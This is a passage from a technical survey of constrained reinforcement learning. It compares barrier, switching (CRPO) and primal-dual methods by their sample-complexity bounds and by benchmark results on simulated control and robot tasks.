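J_0(π) + ζ Σ_i log(d_i − J_i(π)), with ζ > 0.

The logarithm falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit, which creates a barrier inside the feasible region. The logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit, so the starting policy must be strictly safe.

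With one constraint, the gradient of this objective is

∇J_0 − [ζ/(d − J_1)] ∇J_1.

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with ζ/(d − J_1) in place of the multiplier. The weight on the cost depends only on the current policy, so unlike the multiplier in NPG-PD, it does not build up over time. In the one-state example, the gradient is zero when ζ/(4 − J_1) = 1, which means the cost J_1 is 4 − ζ. With ζ = 0.1, the method's target cost is 3.9, and the reward is 0.1 lower as a result.

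When the class contains all policies, the lost reward is at most ζ regardless of the Slater margin. The barrier objective is concave in the occupancy measure, so its maximiser π_ζ also maximises the Lagrangian with λ = ζ/(d − J_1(π_ζ)). Therefore

J_0(π*) ≤ J_0(π_ζ) + λ(d − J_1(π_ζ)) = J_0(π_ζ) + ζ.

A fixed κ can reduce reward by up to κ/(ξ(1−γ)), but the barrier sets its distance from the limit according to the problem. In the small-margin example with ζ = 0.1, the slack is only 0.001 because each unit of slack reduces reward by 100 units.

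Reaching π_ζ from samples is harder, since the gradient grows rapidly near the limit and a step that is too large can cross it. The cost estimate must also be accurate relative to the remaining slack. Ni and Kamgarpour estimate values by averaging n runs of fixed length. Apart from a small error from cutting the runs short, their bound on the estimation error is

√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ((1−γ)√n)

with probability at least 1−δ. At γ = 0.9 and 99 per cent confidence, an error of at most 2 takes about 265 runs, which is enough when the slack is 4. At a slack of 0.1, an error of at most 0.05 takes about 424,000 runs for a single policy.

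The method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples in total and no generative model. Its final policy is within ε of optimal, plus an error from the policy class, and with high probability all its iterates are feasible. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with C-NPG-PDA, which needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over its iterates. A general analysis of log-barrier methods would need about 1/ε⁷ samples and guarantee only a point with a small gradient. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a weaker form of the Fisher condition and a bounded approximation error, which together ensure that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value.

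CRPO can also stay safe throughout learning if values are exact, there is one constraint and the starting policy is safe. As in the bound on its last policy's violation, only reward steps can raise the cost, so it is enough to set the test's threshold below d by the most that one such step can add. That margin is of order α, so the dependence on T stays the same. In the one-state example with α = 0.01, no step changes the cost by more than 0.25, so a threshold of 3.75 suffices. If the starting policy plays fast 10 per cent of the time, the cost rises to 3.55 and then alternates between 3.78 and 3.55, never exceeding 4.

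This argument does not extend directly to estimated values. If the critic is inaccurate, a step meant to lower the cost can raise it, and several such steps in a row could push the policy past the limit before a correct step brings it back.

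## The fewest samples any method can need

The sample counts so far are upper bounds, which show how many samples are enough for a particular algorithm. A lower bound shows how many samples every algorithm needs.

A minimax lower bound of N samples means that any algorithm that reaches accuracy ε with probability at least 1−δ on every CMDP of a given size needs at least N samples on at least one of them. It may need far fewer on the others. The usual proof constructs several CMDPs that produce almost the same data but require different policies. An algorithm with too few samples cannot tell them apart, so it fails on at least one.

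A lower-bound proof depends only on the data and the returned policy. The bound therefore applies whether the algorithm finds the policy by switching between reward and constraint updates, as CRPO does, by learning a multiplier, as NPG-PD does, or by solving a linear program. A lower bound for a generative model also applies to an agent that can only follow its own trajectories, because an agent with a simulator can reproduce those trajectories by querying only the state-action pairs they reach.

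### Matching bounds for finite problems

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for finite, discounted CMDPs with one constraint and a generative model. The bounds match up to logarithmic factors for both feasibility targets.

| Target | Samples that are necessary and sufficient |
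|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Strict feasibility | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²) |

The lower bound for relaxed feasibility comes from earlier work on unconstrained MDPs. An unconstrained MDP is a CMDP whose limit every policy meets, so learning a CMDP cannot be easier in the worst case. The matching upper bound shows that it is also no harder when the policy may violate the limit by ε.

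Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by 1/(ξ(1−γ))². This factor is 1 when the margin ξ is at its maximum, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the factor is about 6 in the one-state example, where the margin is 4, and 40,000 in the small-margin version, where the margin is 0.05.

### Why the margin enters squared

Vaswani and colleagues explain the extra factor with a choice between two actions. One earns the maximum reward but goes ξ over the cost limit, while the other earns nothing and stays ξ under it. The small-margin example has this form, with ξ = 0.05, and its best policy chooses the fast action half the time and earns a reward of 5.

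Suppose the algorithm overestimates the cost of always playing slow by 0.005, so that its slack appears to be 0.045 instead of 0.05. To stay within the limit, it must then play slow with probability 0.05/0.095, or about 0.53, and the reward falls by 0.26 to 4.74. In general, an error of e in the cost reduces the reward by about e/(4ξ(1−γ)). To keep this loss below ε, the algorithm must know the cost to within an error of order εξ(1−γ), and the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of that error.

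Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm can ignore a cost error of order ε because the policy may exceed the limit by that much.

The formal lower bound uses a CMDP that hides the same choice among |S||A| candidates. From a fixed starting state, the agent can move through a binary tree to any of about |S| branches. At the end of each branch, it chooses between a safe state and a risky one. The safe state earns nothing and keeps the total cost below the limit by ξ. The risky state earns 1 per step until the agent leaves, and puts the total cost over the limit by an amount of order ξ. Each action in a risky state has its own probability of keeping the agent there for another step.

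In the reference problem, one branch has a slightly higher probability of staying than all the others. In each alternative problem, a single action in some other branch is slightly better still. A longer stay earns more reward and reduces the excess cost, so the agent can choose the risky state more often. If the excess falls by order εξ(1−γ), the probability of choosing the risky state rises by order ε(1−γ). Each visit to that state is worth about 1/(1−γ), so the reward rises by order ε, and an algorithm that fails to find the better action misses its target.

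The number of samples follows from the difficulty of detecting that action. Write e = εξ(1−γ) for the change in cost. The probabilities of staying differ by order (1−γ)²e, and one observation has a variance of order 1−γ. Telling them apart takes about

(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²e)² = 1 / ((1−γ)³e²) = 1 / ((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²)

samples. Any of the |S||A| pairs could be the better one, so the algorithm needs this many for each pair. The theorem requires γ close to 1, and small ε and δ.

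The lower bound also shows that tightening the limit is a sample-efficient way to avoid violations. The general conversion from relaxed to strict feasibility multiplies a sample count of order 1/ε² by 4/(ξ(1−γ))². Applying it to the relaxed bound of Vaswani and colleagues gives a sample count that matches the strict lower bound up to constants and logarithms, so no other technique can improve on it by more than those factors in the worst case.

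### One data set for every update

The algorithm that reaches these bounds is a primal-dual method, but it collects all its data before the first update.

1. It queries the simulator N times for every state-action pair and estimates each transition probability by the share of samples that led to that next state.
2. It adds a small random amount to every reward, and loosens or tightens the cost limit depending on the target.
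3. For the current multiplier λ_t, it finds an optimal policy of the unconstrained MDP with reward c_0 − λ_t c_1 in the estimated model.
4. It moves λ_t by a gradient step, projects it onto an interval and rounds it to the nearest point on a fine grid. It then returns to step 3.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random. It optimises the policy fully for each multiplier, whereas NPG-PD takes a single policy step. Full optimisation requires more computation but no more samples.

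Reusing the data is likely to make each policy's estimated value too high, because the algorithm chooses policies that look good in the estimated model. One remedy is to make the estimates accurate for all policies at once. Vaswani and colleagues note that any method of solving the estimated CMDP would then work, but the number of samples needed for relaxed feasibility rises to |S|²|A|/((1−γ)³ε²).

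Limiting the number of policies that the algorithm can choose avoids the additional factor of |S|. The grid allows only finitely many multipliers, and so finitely many reward functions. With high probability, the random perturbation gives each state a single best action, separated from the second best by at least a certain gap. Because of this gap, for each state-action pair, the optimal policy belongs to a finite list that does not depend on the samples from that pair. Standard concentration bounds hold for every policy on the list, and covering all lists and multipliers adds only logarithmic factors.

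For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the limit by 3ε/8, so the optimal policy π* has some slack in the estimated model even if the true problem has almost none. That slack bounds the multiplier by order 1/(ε(1−γ)), and the result does not depend on ξ. For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit by order εξ(1−γ), which requires a value for ξ. The user can estimate ξ to within a factor of two with about |S||A|/((1−γ)³ξ²) further queries.

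The constants in the proof are again large. For two state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the relaxed formula gives 200,000 samples without the constants and about 5 · 10¹⁰ with them. The rough count for CRPO with the Hoeffding bound was 3.5 · 10¹¹ at the same accuracy, only about seven times as many. At ε = 0.01 the ratio grows to several hundred.

The proof also sets the number of rounds at about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴), which is 2.6 · 10¹¹ in this example. Each round solves an MDP. The sample bound is near-optimal, but running this many rounds would take far too much computing time to be practical.

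### Other settings

Later papers prove rates of order 1/ε² in four other settings, although only some of these rates have matching lower bounds.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to m constraints. The relaxed bound grows like m and the strict bound like m³. The bound for CSPDA, the zero-violation method of Bai and colleagues, grows only like m but has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). Ignoring constants, CSPDA's bound is lower than the strict bound when m² exceeds 1/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.9 means four or more constraints.

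Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that m³ may be too high, and part of it looks avoidable. To bound the reward lost through tightening, they bound each multiplier separately and multiply by m. If one policy is below every limit by ξ, the argument behind Lemma 3 bounds the sum of all the multipliers by 1/((1−γ)ξ), so this step should not need the factor m.

When the state space is too large for a table, the algorithm needs structure to generalise from one state to another. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in n known features of the state-action pair. Their algorithm samples only about n well-chosen pairs and reuses those samples in every round, both to solve the unconstrained problem and to evaluate the resulting policy.

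Their general theorem applies to any solver and any evaluation method with errors of at most f. For relaxed feasibility, the gap is at most 4f and the violation at most 6f. Tightening the limit by 4f eliminates the violation and gives a gap of at most 16f/(ξ(1−γ)), which is 40f in the one-state example and 3,200f in the small-margin version. In the tabular case, the framework achieves the same rates as Vaswani and colleagues without estimating a transition model, so the saving comes from reusing the data and doesn't depend on having an explicit model.

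For n features, the relaxed bound exceeds a known lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs by a factor of 1/(1−γ). Liu, Yang and Vaswani only conjecture that the strict bound has the right dependence on n, ε and ξ.

Some problems have no natural discount factor, so the aim is to maximise the average reward per step while keeping the average cost under a limit. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, measure the difficulty of such a problem by two quantities. The bias span is the most that the starting state can change the total reward or cost, measured relative to the long-run average. The transient time is how long a policy takes, on average, to reach the states it will keep revisiting. If M is the sum of upper bounds on these two quantities, their algorithm needs about |S||A|M/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and |S||A|M/(ξ²ε²)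 for strict feasibility.

These upper bounds assume a condition on the variance of the discounted values of every deterministic policy. The full matching lower bound for strict feasibility covers only algorithms that take the same number of samples from every state-action pair. For algorithms that choose their queries adaptively, Wei and colleagues prove only the part of this bound that depends on the bias span. An adaptive algorithm might therefore need fewer samples on problems with a long transient time.

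All of these results assume a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that can only run episodes of H steps from the start. The agent estimates a transition model. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost. It updates the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some time step has doubled. Between updates, it chooses policies by running a primal-dual loop on the estimated model.

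This agent needs about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. For strict feasibility it needs |S||A|H⁵/(ξ²ε²) episodes. Liu, Li and Yang compare this with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues by treating H as 1/(1−γ). The comparison is suggestive, but the lower bound counts single transitions in a discounted problem, while each episode contains H transitions. Liu, Li and Yang also say their work assumes that the agent knows a safe policy and its true cost.

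| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m constraints, simulator | m\|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)³ε²) | m³\|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²) | transitions |
| n linear features, simulator | n² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | n² / ((1−γ)⁶ξ²ε²) | transitions |
| Average reward, simulator | \|S\|\|A\|M / ε² | \|S\|\|A\|M / (ξ²ε²) | transitions |
| Episodes of H steps, no simulator | \|S\|\|A\|H³ / ε² | \|S\|\|A\|H⁵ / (ξ²ε²) | episodes |

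### Where the distance to 1/ε⁴ comes from

The analyses of CRPO and NPG-PD show that about 1/ε⁴ samples are enough, while the lower bounds grow only as 1/ε². The difference could come from weaker access to the environment, from re-estimating the values at each update, or from proofs that overestimate how many samples the methods need.

The online method reaches 1/ε² without a simulator, so weaker access does not by itself worsen the dependence on ε. It does make rarely visited states harder to sample. If the current policy reaches a state in one run out of a thousand, a sample from that state takes about a thousand runs, whereas a simulator needs a single query. The online method steers toward poorly known actions, but CRPO and NPG-PD have no such mechanism. In CRPO's bound, the extra samples needed because of rare visits appear only in the constants.

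Repeated estimation accounts for the power of ε, as the next table shows. It leaves out logarithms and all other factors.

| Method | Updates | New samples per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO and NPG-PD | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| PMD-PD with sampled values | 1/ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| PD-ANPG | 1/ε² | constant | 1/ε² |
| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed feasibility | 1/ε⁴ | none after the first 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

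A switching method such as CRPO could also reuse its data. Given a simulator, it could estimate a transition model once and compute exact values in that model for every step and threshold test. CRPO would then be one way of solving the estimated CMDP, so the sample count of |S|²|A|/((1−γ)³ε²) should apply to it. The switching rule therefore does not require the total number of samples to scale as 1/ε⁴. Removing the second factor of |S| would need a new argument, because each CRPO policy depends on many past steps and need not be optimal for any reward on a finite grid.

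For methods that draw fresh samples at each update, the sample bound also depends on the proof. Mondal and Aggarwal's analysis reduced the bound for primal-dual methods to 1/ε² under stronger assumptions, but CRPO's threshold test prevents the same reduction.

The powers of 1/(1−γ) can matter more than the power of ε. CRPO's full statement leads to |S||A|/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴), compared with |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) for the relaxed lower bound. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the extra 1/ε² is a factor of 100, and the extra powers of 1/(1−γ) are a factor of 10,000. Part of the factor of 10,000 comes from loose steps in the proof, such as the bound on log Z_t.

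For strict feasibility, the gap between the upper and lower bounds also grows as the margin shrinks. Tightening the limit multiplies a sample count that scales as 1/ε⁴ by order 1/(ξ(1−γ))⁴, whereas the lower bound contains only a factor of 1/(ξ(1−γ))². In the small-margin example, these factors are 1.6 billion and 40,000.

No published lower bound seems to separate switching methods from primal-dual ones. Such a bound would have to restrict how an algorithm uses its data, for example by requiring fresh samples from the current policy at every update. Otherwise, both types of method can work from the same estimated model.

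## What the experiments show

The constants in the proved bounds are too loose to predict how long a real run will take. Simulated tasks give more practical evidence, but little of it compares primal-only and primal-dual methods directly. Xu and colleagues found that CRPO, a primal-only method, did better than a primal-dual method on two tasks. Ding and colleagues tested NPG-PD only against methods that do not switch between reward and constraint updates.

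### CRPO on Cartpole and Acrobot

Cartpole is the cart-and-pole task described at the start, with one cost for entering any of five zones and another for letting the pole lean. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4, and the zones cover about a fifth of it. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees.

Acrobot is a pendulum with two links and a motor at the joint between them. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the agent earns 1 when the free end is at a height of 0.5. Two costs penalise a torque of +1, one while the first link swings anticlockwise and the other while the second link swings anticlockwise relative to the first.

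Both methods used a softmax policy network with two hidden layers of 128 units and trained it with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which takes natural gradient steps and limits how far each one moves the policy. CRPO had a tolerance of η = 0.5 on both tasks. The primal-dual baseline started with its multiplier λ at 0, and Xu and colleagues tuned the multiplier's step size for each task. The grid they report runs from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lists 0.005 twice, so one entry is probably a misprint. The best step size was 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot.

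Averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds, CRPO's costs fell below the limits much sooner than the baseline's and then stayed close to them. The baseline also ended with a policy that met the limits, but it tended to reduce the costs too much or too little, and it earned less reward. TRPO without constraints earned the most reward and violated the limits. Xu and colleagues show these results as learning curves and do not quantify CRPO's advantage. They took the faster drop in cost as support for the difference between the proved violation rates, but the later analysis of NPG-PD removed that difference.

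Part of the difference in speed probably comes from starting the multiplier λ at 0. If the starting policy exceeds a limit by 50, a step of 0.0005 takes 40 updates to raise λ to 1, the same delay as in the one-state example. A larger step shortens the delay, but Xu and colleagues found that too large a step made the baseline overly cautious. They did not try a positive starting value. They also left out the improved multiplier update from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020).

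To test whether CRPO needs similar tuning, Xu and colleagues ran it on Acrobot with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The learning curves were almost the same. But an Acrobot episode can incur up to 500 of each cost, so even a tolerance of 10 is 2 per cent of the range. In the one-state example, the violation approached the tolerance η as the steps became smaller, so a user who cannot accept an excess of 10 would still have to choose a smaller tolerance.

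### NPG-PD on six simulated robots

Ding and colleagues trained six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator to walk or swim under a speed limit of 25. They used OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, to compare the sampled version of NPG-PD with four other methods, none of which was a switching method. Two were the standard Lagrangian methods TRPOLag and PPOLag. TRPOLag uses TRPO for the policy step, while PPOLag uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler way to limit the change in the policy. The other two were Constrained Update Projection (CUP) and First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS).

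| Task | Result for NPG-PD |
|---|---|
| Ant, Humanoid | higher reward than all four baselines, at similar cost |
| HalfCheetah | strong performance, which Ding and colleagues group with Ant and Humanoid |
| Walker2d | level with PPOLag, ahead of the other three |
| Hopper | slowed by early oscillation, but higher final reward than CUP and FOCOPS |
| Swimmer | competitive with CUP and FOCOPS |

Each curve is based on three seeds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1,000 bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample draws three results at random from the original three, with replacement. The chance of drawing the worst result all three times is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent, and the same is true of the best. If Ding and colleagues used the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, the interval therefore runs from the worst seed to the best. The range of three independent runs has only a 75 per cent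 chance of containing the median outcome, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

The oscillation on Hopper matches the cycling in the one-state example. Ding and colleagues say this behaviour is common in primal-dual methods and leave it to future work.

### Independent comparisons

Independent studies offer little direct evidence on how CRPO compares with a learned multiplier. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested several OmniSafe algorithms on nine operations research problems, such as scheduling power generators, blending raw materials and managing supply chain stock. Performance varied widely, with some tasks proving tractable and others exposing fundamental limitations of current methods.

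These tasks are very different from Cartpole and Acrobot. In the generator problem, for example, the agent decides which generators to switch on and how much power each should produce. The cost penalises changes that are too fast, generators that switch on or off too soon, and overloaded transmission lines. The simulator also corrects many infeasible actions before it applies them. These penalties are never negative, so no policy could be strictly safe if the limit were zero. CRPO's results on Cartpole and Acrobot may therefore not hold for these tasks.

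*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) compares CRPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on three MuJoCo robots, with five seeds. On Ant, CRPO earned a much higher return than CPO but failed more often during training. When the agent also received a learned representation of safety, CRPO failed far less often on Ant and earned about the same return as before. The number of failures therefore depends on what the policy can observe as well as on the switching rule. The comparison does not test a learned multiplier, because CPO solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of carrying a multiplier from one update to the next.

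### How sensitive a learned multiplier is

The most detailed evidence on tuning comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO policies on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard suite of simulated robot tasks with costs. Four of the tasks involve navigating around hazards and four involve a speed limit. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier with two ways of learning one, at two cost limits. They ran each setting with 10 seeds, for 35 million steps per seed, making 2,480 runs in total.

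The gradient rule is the multiplier update of NPG-PD without the upper limit on λ. The alternative, from Stooke and colleagues, is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool of control engineering:

λ = [ K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (running total of excess) + K_D · (latest rise in cost) ]_+.

The gradient rule uses only the running total. The K_P term, like the extra term in PMD-PD, lets the policy react to an excess before the total has grown. In the one-state example, the K_P term and the entropy term in RPG-PD both damp the cycles, but only the K_P term leaves the resting point at the correct cost of 4.

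The next table summarises the average costs that Spoor and colleagues report for the last 5 per cent of training, across 16 combinations of task and limit.

| Multiplier | Combinations with average cost above the limit | Average cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | 4 of 16 | 78 to 111% |
| PID rule | 7 of 16 | 41 to 275% |
| Fixed at the estimated λ* | 7 of 16 | 2 to 127% |

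The simple gradient rule's average cost therefore ended fairly close to the limit on every task, but individual runs varied much more. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, its average cost was 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some runs probably ended well above the limit. When Spoor and colleagues also considered the return, neither learning rule was consistently better, and the ranking changed between limits on the same task.

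The theory partly predicts the poor results for a fixed multiplier. As in the one-state example, knowing λ* may not be enough to identify the policy that meets the limit. Near λ*, a small error in the multiplier can also change the cost a lot.

The PID results are weaker evidence about the control rule than they appear. Spoor and colleagues set K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, so the rule sums the excesses and counts the latest one twice. This is close to a gradient rule with a step of 0.0001, whereas the gradient rule they tested had a nominal step of 0.035, which is 350 times as large. The worst overshoot was on a navigation task called PointGoal, where the average cost was 27.5 with a limit of 10. At that excess of 17.5, the running total raises λ by only 0.00175 per update. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and raising λ by 1 takes about a third of them.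 The overshoot may therefore reflect sensitivity to the step size, which the study did not vary separately.

One step size may have worked for the gradient rule on all eight tasks because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. The change of units in the small-margin example has a similar purpose. Without such rescaling, the useful range of λ can differ greatly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 and records the last one before the agent's return falls to 75 per cent or less of its unconstrained return. This value was 1 on DarkRoom, a simple navigation task, 10 on two robot tasks and 30 on two others. The paper uses it as both the upper limit for λ and the multiplier step, so a user can set both without knowing the Slater margin.

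Researchers are still trying to reduce the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances and includes the gradient and PID rules as special cases. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the multiplier oscillated under the ordinary Lagrangian, while an augmented Lagrangian reached the safety threshold much faster. *CSPO* (2026) also explicitly tests for recovery from violations and reduced oscillation on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

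### What benchmark runs can test

Benchmark runs can measure how much tuning a method needs, how far its costs exceed the limit during training, and how much reward it earns when its costs are near that limit. They are much less suited to testing the theorems, because the algorithms in the experiments differ from those in the proofs.

TRPO sets each step's length adaptively, while CRPO's theorem assumes a step size α fixed in advance. If the step size α_t varies, the budget inequality weights iteration t by α_t. The guarantee then applies to a policy drawn from N_0 with probability proportional to α_t rather than uniformly, and the tolerance has to satisfy a new condition.

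Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem for neural networks, but it covers networks with a single hidden layer of m units and leaves an error of order 1/((1−γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)). At γ = 0.9, reducing this error to 0.1 requires about 10²⁸ units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their Cartpole network had two hidden layers of 128 units each.

Deep networks can also distort the measured trade-off between reward and cost. For exact solutions over all policies, the best reward is a concave function of the cost limit, so each increase in the limit adds less reward. On Hopper, Spoor and colleagues found a curve that is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. A concave curve cannot steepen again, so this one must partly reflect how well PPO trained the network, or noise between runs.

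Noise makes it hard to measure a convergence rate. A run 100 times longer should reduce the violation by a factor of 10 if the rate is 1/√T, but only by a factor of about 3 if it is T^(−1/4). On PointGoal with a limit of 25, the gradient rule's average excess was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across runs. Detecting an excess a tenth as large, at two standard errors, would take about 500 runs instead of 10. The optimality gap is even harder to measure, because nobody knows the reward of the best feasible policy on these tasks.

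The dependence on the Slater margin ξ is also hard to isolate. In the speed-limit tasks, a robot that stands still incurs no cost, so the margin equals the limit, and raising the limit from 25 to 400 makes the margin 16 times larger. With the gradient rule, the average costs were 89 to 111 per cent of the smaller limit and 79 to 95 per cent of the larger one. But changing the limit also changes the optimal multiplier and how hard the policy is to learn. The one-state example, which has a known solution, avoids some of this confounding because lowering the limit from 4 to 0.4 makes the margin ten times smaller but leaves λ* at 1.
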